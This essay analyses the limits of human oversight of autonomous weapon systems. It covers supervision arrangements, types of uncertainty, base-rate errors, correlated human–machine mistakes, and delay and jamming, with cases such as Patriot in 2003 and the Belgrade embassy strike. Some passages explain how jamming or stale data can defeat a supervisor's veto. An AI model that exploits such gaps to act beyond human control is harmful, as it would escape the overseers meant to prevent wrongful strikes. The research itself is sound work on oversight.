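# Situation uncertainty and the limits of human oversight in autonomous military operations

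## What is situation uncertainty, and what does supervising an autonomous military system involve?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People are still responsible for it. Someone may have to approve each attack, watch the system with the power to stop it, or set the limits of its mission before launch. Situation uncertainty is what those people do not know about the circumstances in which the system acts or will act. It limits supervision because a person can correct the system's mistake only if they know in time about something its sensors and software have missed.

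A patrolling drone is a small-scale example of the problem. In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that watches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a human supervisor, who decides whether to attack. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, quotes this passage and the ministry's comment that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval.

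Suppose the drone is looking for mobile rocket launchers and reports one beside a farm track. The supervisor has a short video, a position, a label reading "launcher" and perhaps a confidence score. She knows why the drone is there and what the morning's intelligence contained, but not whether the long shape under the tarpaulin is a launcher or irrigation pipe. She cannot see into the farmhouse forty metres away, and the video may be a minute old. If she approves the attack, people may walk into the yard before the missile arrives. She may also have no idea how well the software identifies objects under tarpaulins, because she has never seen the images its developers trained it on.

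### Three arrangements for supervision

In this mission the supervisor works under prior approval, commonly called "human in the loop", which means that a human must authorise each attack. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive, classes weapons of this sort as semi-autonomous because they engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. A fire-and-forget homing missile still counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the chosen target very probably the only one in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. Human selection can therefore depend on an estimate of what other targets are nearby, even in the most tightly supervised category.

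Under supervision with a veto ("human on the loop"), the system attacks unless a human stops it. The American term is "operator-supervised", and the directive requires a design that lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with such defensive systems. These weapons protect ships, vehicles and bases against missiles, rockets and aircraft that may arrive too fast for a person to respond to each one. Their operators set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch in case they need to switch it off.

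Under advance limits ("human out of the loop" or "off the loop"), people restrict the targets, area, duration and number of attacks before launch and take no part afterwards, so they make all their judgements before the situation arises. Some sensor-fuzed munitions already work roughly like this, with the sensor triggering the attack when an object matches the expected signature. As Article 36 noted, the argument that such weapons are lawful depends on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where, or for how long, it operates.

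One system may move between these arrangements during a mission, and the US directive covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The drone over the farm track could require approval while its video link is good. If six launchers appeared at once, its commander might switch it to supervision with a veto. If jamming then cut the link, only the limits set at launch would remain. Each switch changes what the human needs to know and when. The supervisor also has to know which arrangement is in force, so the directive calls for an interface that clearly shows what the operator must do and what the system will do.

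Describing the arrangement also avoids part of a long dispute over definitions. Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Strictly speaking, a drone that is waiting for approval is not acting as an autonomous weapon system, though the same drone may be acting as one ten minutes later. It is usually easier to establish what the human does in a given attack than to classify the weapon.

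### Five kinds of uncertainty

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, called war "the realm of uncertainty" in *On War* (1832). He estimated that three quarters of the factors behind action in war are hidden in fog, to varying degrees. Better reconnaissance has since reduced the shortage of information, but a US Army manual on command also lists information that commanders misread, information that contradicts itself, and too much information. A better camera on a drone helps with the shortage but may add to the excess.

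Identification uncertainty is doubt about whether an object or person is what the system takes it to be, such as whether an apparent launcher is really a load of pipe. It applies to friendly forces as well as enemies. Horowitz and Scharre recount that the American Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft early in the Iraq War in 2003.

Context uncertainty is doubt about who and what is near the target, and whether it is still a lawful target. Even if a vehicle has been correctly labeled as a launcher, a family may be sheltering behind it, or its crew may have come out with their hands up. Suchman (2016), an anthropologist of technology, argued in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that resolving this doubt is especially hard to delegate to a machine. Sensors may pick out a human being, she wrote, but they cannot make the distinctions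 among people that the law requires, such as that between a fighter who poses a threat and one who is surrendering. Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2016, which weakens her claim about sensors. It does less to weaken her other point, that the law defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no set of visible features to code.

Time-and-place uncertainty is not knowing when or where the system will attack. A commander who sends the drone along sixty kilometres of road for six hours has in effect authorised a strike at an unknown place and time on that road. Article 36 (2016) reasoned that a larger area and a longer duration necessarily reduce control in environments of equal complexity, because people and objects come and go unpredictably and the commander's own intentions may change. Area alone is a poor measure of this uncertainty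 because environments differ in complexity, and a large patch of open sea can be easier to understand than one city block.

Behaviour uncertainty is doubt about how the system itself will respond to the conditions it meets. For example, the drone's developers may have tested it in summer, but now there is snow on the tarpaulin. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, sees a particular difficulty in machine learning, where software derives its rules from examples. According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, using machine learning in targeting raises fundamental questions of "inherent unpredictability". Testing removes only some of this doubt. Suchman borrows a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, during the debate over American missile defence. Engineers can check that a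 program carries out its specification, but simulated tests can never show for certain whether the specification fits the conditions the program will meet.

The last kind is the unforeseen situation, one that neither designers nor commanders considered, so nobody gave it a probability. For example, a dam might fail and villagers might escape by road in army lorries that retreating troops left behind. Every vehicle would match the target description, but all the passengers would be civilians. The US directive allows for such cases in general terms, listing "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, alongside jamming, decoys and software errors. Enemies also create these situations on purpose. Suchman points out that opponents in combat often work hard to discover and defeat any assumption about how they will behave, which rarely happens in the settings where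 automation has done well.

### Chance, missing knowledge and surprise

These kinds of uncertainty differ in what a supervisor can do about them. For example, suppose the drone's software mislabels one in twenty of the vehicles it reports, and that its errors are independent of one another. Patrols with 40 reports will then average two errors (40 × 0.05), but about one patrol in eight will have none (0.95 to the power 40 is roughly 0.13), and about one in seven will have four or more. This is chance variation, and even a supervisor who knew the exact error rate would not know which reports were wrong, though a commander could reduce the expected harm by allowing fewer attacks.

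However, nobody knows the error rate exactly. Suppose the figure of one in twenty comes from a trial in which the software mislabelled 10 of 200 vehicles. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate then runs from about 3 to about 9 per cent. This uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more testing can reduce it. If the software mislabelled 100 of 2,000 vehicles, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 6 per cent. The uncertainty about the load under the tarpaulin also comes from missing knowledge. The load is already either pipe or a launcher, and a second pass from a lower angle might show which.

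The lorries full of villagers fit neither description. The trial contained no such vehicles, so the interval does not cover them, and repeating the same trial ten times would only make the figure look more trustworthy than it is. A confidence score on the supervisor's screen has the same weakness if the software computes it from past examples. It can indicate that the software cannot clearly distinguish a launcher from a lorry, but it carries little information about whether "hostile vehicle" is still a suitable category for anything on that road. A supervisor needs either some general ability to notice that things are odd and halt the attack, or a mission so narrow that few unforeseen situations can arise.

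### What a supervisor needs

Researchers on human performance use the term "situation awareness" for perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. Mica Endsley, the American researcher who first formally defined the term in 1988, treats these as three ascending levels. At the first level, the drone's supervisor notices two people and an open gate. At the second, she understands that they are farm workers loading pipe. At the third, she predicts that they will still be in the yard when a missile could arrive. A drone's report mostly helps with the first level, but a decision to attack depends on all three.

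Some critics call the concept of situation awareness circular, because investigators infer from an operator's bad decision that the operator lost awareness, then use that loss to explain the decision. Others objected to a meta-analysis that found awareness closely linked to performance, because it counted only positive, statistically significant correlations. The three levels are therefore more useful as a checklist of what a supervisor must know than as an explanation of why a supervisor failed.

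Real supervision requires four conditions at the same time: relevant information, time to use it, an understanding of the system, and a working means to intervene. These conditions closely follow the "key elements" of human control that Article 36 proposed in 2016, which also include accountability. Accountability matters for what happens after an attack and may make people more careful beforehand, but it cannot by itself help a supervisor identify an object such as a load of pipe.

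Relevant information covers the target, its surroundings and the purpose of the attack. No one person needs to have all of it. A pilot who bombs a fixed target relies on the lawyers, planners and commanders who chose it earlier, and Horowitz and Scharre accept this as normal so long as each person answers for his or her own part. Time is a separate condition because information goes out of date. A judgement that a yard is empty may be correct when made but is of little use once the yard has filled. Understanding the system means knowing, among other things, which objects will match its target profile, including objects that nobody intends to hit. Without that understanding, a supervisor has no basis for doubting a label, and nothing counters automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

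How a human can intervene depends on the arrangement. Under prior approval, refusing is enough. Under supervision with a veto, the stop command has to reach the weapon before the munition reaches the target. Under advance limits, nobody intervenes after launch, so the limits themselves must prevent unwanted strikes. Horowitz and Scharre warn against treating recall as essential, since nobody could ever call back a stone from a sling. The comparison is fair for a missile that flies for thirty seconds, but much less convincing for a drone that searches for targets for six hours, because the thrower of a stone can see roughly where it will land and what is there.

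### "Meaningful human control"

These conditions are usually debated under the term "meaningful human control", which means that humans have enough information, time and power to shape the use of force. Article 36 introduced the phrase in its 2013 paper. The British government had promised parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control", and the organisation replied that the government could keep that promise by having a human merely set some parameters of a mission. It asked for adequate information about the target and its context, a positive human action to start each attack, and accountability for the outcome. By May 2014 the phrase had become a major theme of the first talks on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and it is still in use. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urges states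 to act now to preserve such control.

Nearly everyone can agree that the word "meaningful" excludes a case described by Horowitz and Scharre, in which a person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. The person technically gives prior approval for every shot but knows nothing about any of the targets.

There is less agreement on what the word includes, partly because people dispute how much the human must know. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of these weapons, asked for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and the ability to react to any unanticipated change. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult. They preferred Article 36's word "adequate", which they take to mean enough to judge whether the attack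 is lawful. Their historical argument is stronger, but "adequate" still leaves open how much doubt about the farmhouse is too much.

People also disagree about whether "meaningful human control" adds a new legal duty or only describes what obeying existing law requires. Some prefer "effective" or "appropriate" to "meaningful", and the US directive uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". Article 36 was not troubled by the dispute over wording, because it thought any of these words would be vague until governments defined the control they had in mind. It chose "meaningful" partly to make them do so.

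A less obvious difficulty is deciding what the human should control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed early on that people were using the phrase for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. Human Rights Watch (2016) took it to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets, including when, where and how weapons are used. Article 36 meant control over individual attacks, but even that is ambiguous, since one attack in law may include several strikes on several objects. If the drone's six hours over sixty kilometres of road count as a single attack, one decision at launch could cover everything it hits, but if each vehicle is a separate attack, someone has to make a judgement about the farm track. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the idea of "an attack" in this way until the legal judgement became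 too general to protect specific people.

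## How does uncertainty stop a supervisor from catching a machine's mistake?

Suppose the software on the drone over the farm track has labelled a load of irrigation pipe as a rocket launcher. The supervisor works under prior approval, so she only has to refuse to stop the attack. Whether she refuses depends on how much of the camera's recording reaches her screen and how long it takes to arrive.

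### One decision, step by step

Military planners often describe a decision as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat a human and an autonomous system as two such loops, which exchange information and may run at very different speeds. They ask how each exchange could fail, then trace the causes and effects of that failure. Their worked example is an imaginary AI assistant that recommends landing orders to air traffic controllers. Its recommendations might change too often or take too long to understand. A controller who repeatedly has this problem may start to ignore the assistant or accept its advice without understanding it.

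On the drone, the first exchange is between the camera and the recognition software. It introduces identification uncertainty, because the tarpaulin hides the features that distinguish pipe from a launcher, and behaviour uncertainty, because nobody has tested the software on snow-covered tarpaulins. The software then reduces the image to a label, a position and a short clip. Most of the context uncertainty enters at this point, because developers who wanted a launcher detector had no reason to make it report on a farmhouse door. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a system may correctly identify enemy combatants and still miss facts that bear on whether anyone should attack them.

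The report then travels over a radio link while the scene changes. The supervisor reads it and makes a judgement. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists three ways she can go wrong: she may not understand the system, she may trust it too much, or she may know too little about the surroundings. She refuses or approves, and her answer travels back. The gap left by unforeseen situations comes before all these steps and was already there when the developers chose the categories.

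### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

To judge how far to trust a label, the supervisor needs both the software's test results and the base rate, which is the proportion of the objects it examines that are real targets.

Suppose the classifier flags 95 per cent of real targets and 2 per cent of other objects. In a trial with 10,000 objects, half of them targets, it flags 4,750 of the 5,000 targets and 100 of the 5,000 other objects, so about 98 per cent of its flags are correct (4,750 out of 4,850). Now suppose only one object in a hundred along the road is a target. Among 10,000 objects, the classifier flags 95 of the 100 targets and 198 of the 9,900 other objects, so about 32 per cent of its flags are correct (95 out of 293). If the base rate (the share of objects that are targets) is *p*, the chance that a flag is correct is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

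The software performs equally well in the trial and on this road. A supervisor who knew only the trial would expect 2 wrong flags in every 100, but on this road about 68 in every 100 would be wrong. She rarely knows the base rate, which may vary between a stretch of road near an army depot and one near a market town. If one object in ten were a target, a flag would be right 84 per cent of the time. Time-and-place uncertainty therefore makes identification uncertainty worse, because a supervisor who does not know where the drone will be looking does not know how likely its flags are to be right.

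The base rate of enemy missiles was very low for the Patriot air defence system in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in 30 days, or roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the system may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If it had mistaken an aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, five million observations would have produced five false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. Patriot units mistakenly attacked coalition aircraft twice, killing three aircrew.

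The board blamed a combination of failures, including a friend-or-foe identification system that performed very poorly and weak links between air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It also found that crews had learned to trust largely automatic software, which suited heavy missile attacks. That trust would be reasonable during such an attack, when many of the fast objects on the radar would be missiles, but it was dangerous over Iraq, where nearly everything in the air was friendly.

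### When a second look helps

A human reviewer can correct much of this, but only by adding information. A supervisor with independent evidence, such as a report from an observer on the ground, might confirm 90 per cent of the true flags and 10 per cent of the false ones. On the road where one object in a hundred is a target, she would confirm about 86 real targets and 20 other objects, so a confirmed flag would be right about 81 per cent of the time. If another reviewer looks at the same image as the software and approves 90 per cent of its flags, whether true or false, a confirmed flag is right 32 per cent of the time, the same as before review.

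| Reviewer | True flags confirmed (of 95) | False flags confirmed (of 198) | Chance that a confirmed flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Independent evidence | about 86 | about 20 | 81% |
| Partly shared evidence, confirms half of false flags | about 86 | 99 | 46% |
| Same image, confirms 90% of both | about 86 | about 178 | 32% |

A supervisor's confirmation changes the odds that a flag is right by the ratio of the rate at which she confirms true flags to the rate at which she confirms false ones. A flag on this road has odds of about 0.48 to 1 of being right. The independent reviewer multiplies these odds by 9 (90 divided by 10), while the reviewer with the same image leaves them unchanged. For confirmed flags to be right 95 per cent of the time, a supervisor who confirms 90 per cent of true flags could confirm only about 2 per cent of false ones. Very few people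 could do that with a short video of a tarpaulin. The reviewer with the same image also turns away about ten real targets while reducing mistaken attacks by only a tenth. A commander could have achieved the same reduction by discarding every tenth flag at random.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same arithmetic. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. After one positive finding, the chance of disease is only 6.5 per cent, but after two independent positive findings it is 83.1 per cent. If the AI mainly summarises an X-ray that the doctor has already read, its finding adds almost nothing.

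Most real cases lie between these extremes, so Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the machine's cues that the human already has. Suppose a supervisor and a classifier each rely on ten equally good cues and have five in common. If the classifier showed her the five cues she lacked, the precision of her estimate (the inverse of its variance) would rise by half. If it gave her only its overall estimate, their formula implies a rise of a third, because she could not separate the new cues from those she had already counted. Their model also suggests that better software alone will not solve the problem, because the overlapping share stays roughly constant as long as the software draws its cues from the same pool. A new type of sensor could change that share, and so could a supervisor who looked somewhere else.

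People also tend to miss the overlap, taking agreement between two sources as independent corroboration when both rest on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. The drone's supervisor might know from training that she mistakes only one ordinary vehicle in ten for a launcher. But she reviews only the vehicles the software flagged, and a shape that fooled the software may well fool her too. If she confirms 90 per cent of the false flags while believing that she confirms 10 per cent, she will think an approved attack has an 81 per cent chance of being right when the true figure is 32 per cent.

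### Why people and machines make the same mistakes

Human and machine errors are linked partly because some cases are hard for both. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on civilian tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. People working without help tended to err on the same items as an AI model, with a correlation of 0.41 (0 means no link). The errors of two different AI models had a correlation of 0.60, which is a reason to be wary of using a second model as the independent reviewer. When people could see a model's suggestions, they corrected fewer of its errors, a pattern that experiments on over-reliance have studied more directly. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that the best partner is one whose errors are negatively correlated with the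 other's, since a decision-maker can then find a strategy that guarantees an improvement.

The supervisor's errors are more correlated with the machine's when both rely on the same sensor. If the tarpaulin hides the difference between pipe and a launcher, even an experienced supervisor can't tell them apart from the same video. A thermal image or a call to someone who can see the yard might reveal the difference. The ICRC has similarly recommended that military decision-support software let users check an output against another source of information.

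A shared database is harder to notice because it can look like several sources. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. An intelligence officer had its street address and estimated its position from maps, using a land navigation technique too rough for aerial targeting. He picked a building about 300 metres from the right one.

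Several checks should have caught this. Staff looked for embassies and other protected sites near the coordinates, but every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. Other reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry, but an analyst had made that entry from the same mistaken location. Tenet called the process circular. In the table's terms, these reviewers had the same image, so their agreement should not have raised anyone's confidence. Some American officials had visited the embassy at its new address and could have provided independent evidence, but nobody consulted them. People made the original mistake, and no autonomous weapon was involved, but a targeting system that drew on the same databases would have had the same gap.

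Displays can also link the supervisor's errors to the software's by leaving out what the software discarded. The drone's software may have considered the label "lorry with pipes" and dropped it as slightly less likely. It may also have detected two people in the yard and filtered them out because they did not match the target profile. If the display shows only the chosen label and a tight crop of the vehicle, the supervisor starts from the software's conclusion and lacks the information she needs to reach a different one.

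### The time condition

Even an independent reviewer is useless if her answer comes too late. Supervision of a particular attack is possible only if

sensing + transmission to the human + assessment + transmission back + action < time available.

A supervisor has until the incoming missile or drone arrives to catch a defensive weapon's mistake, or until the facts behind the decision stop being true in an attack on a ground target. Researchers on remote driving count delay similarly. *LAVQA* (2025) defines decision latency as the operator's response time plus network transmission time in both directions.

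Sensing alone can use up much of the available time. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulated the defence of a coast against small drones. Radar and radio detections had to agree within three seconds, and a camera had to confirm the object before a human could authorise a response. In a hypothetical case, a hostile drone that comes into range one kilometre away and flies at 30 metres per second would arrive in about 33 seconds. If gathering evidence that agrees takes 12 seconds and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the drone, the human has about six seconds to deliberate. A three-second communication delay in each direction would use up all six. The commander could skip the camera check, which would give the human more time but weaker evidence.

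In the farmyard, the missile's flight time matters most. The farmhouse is forty metres from the vehicle, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers that in 29 seconds. Suppose the video is ten seconds old, the approval takes one second to reach the drone and the missile flies for 20 seconds. Someone who leaves the house just after the last image the supervisor sees will be standing beside the vehicle when the missile lands. Removing the video delay would still leave 21 seconds, enough for the same person to come within about eleven metres of the vehicle. Being able to divert the missile in flight would help the supervisor, but thinking faster would not.

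A system can also make old information look new. Borghoff and colleagues gave each piece of evidence an expiry time so that the system would reject anything stale. But their software dated a confirmed threat from the moment of confirmation, regardless of how old the evidence was. A threat based on a two-second-old camera image therefore stayed valid for another ten seconds. Human authorisations lasted 15 seconds, during which the system could issue the same mission again without new approval. Longer expiry times keep evidence usable when the network is slow, but they also let the system act on a situation that no longer exists. The designers chose these values themselves, and a supervisor would need to know them to judge what her approval covers.

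Moving decisions earlier eases the time pressure. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) observe that control during a mission has current information but may have little time for thought, while control beforehand has more time but less accurate information. They recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. This seems right where the important facts change slowly, but it does little to help with a sudden change such as the person leaving the farmhouse.

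### Jamming, delay and lost links

Enemies have good reason to attack the radio link, because it carries both the supervisor's information and her commands. Jamming can defeat her oversight without cutting the link completely. Suppose a system announces an attack ten seconds in advance so that she can veto it. She needs six seconds to spot a mistake, and the signal takes a second each way, which leaves two seconds to spare. A jammer that adds three seconds of delay makes her veto arrive too late, even though her screen still shows a working connection. Sending a smaller, coarser image would reduce the delay, but the image may no longer show people near the target.

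When the link fails altogether, the effect depends on whether the drone needs prior approval to attack or can attack unless a supervisor vetoes it. A drone that needs approval holds its fire and loses the target, unless it already has permission. A drone subject only to a veto attacks unsupervised, as if a supervisor had looked and agreed. A designer can make a veto safer by requiring a continuous signal from the operator, but the enemy could then stop the weapon by jamming that signal.

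Links also fail without enemy interference. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*, reported that a global outage of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 left two dozen unmanned US Navy vessels drifting off California for almost an hour. In tests that April, Starlink had struggled with the data needed to control several vehicles at once. Delay may therefore be worst when many systems are reporting and the supervisor is busiest, a problem separate from the limit on how many systems one person can watch. The drifting boats caused no harm because operations stopped, but in battle a commander may not want a weapon that stops. Designers could instead let the weapon finish an attack without a link, but the supervisor would then know nothing about what happened after the last image she received.

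A stop command also has to take physical effect. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a system in which a language model commands drones through a server that checks each instruction. The checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds to the time needed to refuse a command, but a moving aircraft takes longer to stop. During flights, a safety pilot held a separate radio switch that acted directly on the autopilot. Such a switch avoids software delays, but it would fail if an enemy jammed its radio signal.

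### Doubt on and off the screen

Sometimes the supervisor can see that the software is uncertain. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a system that gives a vessel similar scores for "military" and "civilian". A user who sees both scores knows that the software cannot tell which it is, and can examine the vessel or ask for another view. If the display showed only the higher-scoring label, "military", the same user would see no sign of the uncertainty. Larwood and colleagues give the simpler example of a light that is green above 50 per cent and red otherwise, which looks the same at 51 per cent as at 99.

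Hidden uncertainty of this kind can also be missing from the records. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) discusses systems that sort disaster casualties remotely and struggle with movement, dirt and people partly out of view. A single confidence score hides these differences, and the log then shows that an operator approved a category but not how uncertain the category was. An investigator who reads such a log will find a human error and may never learn that the operator had no basis for judging the category. In other cases, the system registers no uncertainty at all. If the software misidentifies the pipe with high confidence, a more accurate display would only show that confidence more clearly.

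Before the Belgrade bombing, the CIA reviewed the target proposal in three meetings without questioning how the officer had found the building, and the target package gave no warning that the location was uncertain. Reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff therefore took the location as fact. They had the authority to object, and about three weeks passed between the work on the target in mid-April and the strike.

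One intelligence officer, who had no role in the targeting, doubted the location because he remembered that the procurement agency's building was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. When he returned on 7 May and learned that the strike was planned for that night, he called Naples again. The aircraft was already on its way, and those who took the call said they understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target.

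## What have experiments found about people supervising machines in unclear situations?

Even a reviewer with her own evidence can catch a machine's mistake only if she acts on that evidence when it contradicts the machine's output. In most experiments on this, people judge an ambiguous image, receive advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong, and decide again. The experimenters count errors of commission, in which a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one. They less often count errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

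### Advice from a random robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments presented to participants as drone warfare, one with 135 students and one with 423 American adults online. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

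When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy on those trials fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The robot's appearance mattered little, and people reversed their answers in 65 per cent of cases even when a plain machine disagreed by text box. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the agreement carried no information. A commander who asks a supervisor how confident she is may therefore learn mostly whether the machine agreed with her.

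Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. They suggest that people might have noticed something wrong with a robot that disagreed half the time, but participants had little chance of noticing, because a competent robot would have disagreed almost as often. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time would disagree with an independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time on about five trials in 12, or 41 per cent (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8). The random robot disagreed on six. Nobody told participants which answers were correct, so they could not check the robot's record. If they believed the robot was right 80 per cent of the time, switching was sensible, because the robot would be right in about 68 per cent of disagreements. Their mistake was to believe, without evidence, that the robot was competent, and in the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves.

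More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so the robot had less influence when it pushed towards killing. But the task mainly tested memory for a symbol, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it does not resemble real targeting. Participants had no training and no second sensor to consult, and the designers had adjusted the difficulty so that people would feel unsure.

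### Cadets and the general public

Aircraft recognition is a fairer test because participants can check the advice against what they see. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

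When an AI advised them, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew a little and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. However, they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a high rate does not by itself show automation bias. Participants also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answers.

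Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the survey respondents. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals (4 to 12 and 15 to 21 per cent) do not overlap.

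The cadets seem to have handled bad advice better than the public, but it is hard to say why. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and combat decisions may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had better evidence of their own for rejecting bad advice. Adjusting for a score out of five removes only part of that advantage. The public had also answered three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers from a single course. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This does not support the earlier curve, although the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a peak in the middle.

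Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

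*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which under-reliance on AI, where people reject good advice, was more common than over-reliance, though the balance depended heavily on context. With an armed drone, the harm depends on which advice the supervisor rejects. If she wrongly rejects the label "launcher", she loses a target, but if she wrongly rejects "civilian lorry", she may kill the driver.

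### Do people defer to machines in particular?

These results may have more to do with advice than with machines. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) found the same in a different kind of decision. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-and-control exercise with an assistant, a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, the cadets had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war.

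The assistant, either a robot or a human, first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 advised by a human. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

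The cadets faced a moral choice with no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show how often advice leads people into error. They all received the two recommendations in the same order, and no group went without advice, so some may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. The similarity between the robot and the human adviser still matters for supervision, because a supervisor may defer just as readily to a human analyst who only passes on the software's label.

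### What monitoring does to awareness

Reviewing advice at least makes a person form a judgement each time. Someone who only watches a machine can miss details for hours with no visible consequence. If the drone's supervisor only watches while the software chooses targets, the farmyard still appears on her screen, but she may not understand why the drone turned towards it or be able to predict what it will do next. When something goes wrong, she has to rebuild her situation awareness before she can act, and she may have only a few seconds.

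In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids for a supervisory control task with doing the task by hand. The aids improved performance and made the work feel easier. But people who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to take over manually.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments also found this trade-off. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from less to more automated and correlated the ranks with results, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51), worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29). Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Most of the participants were students.

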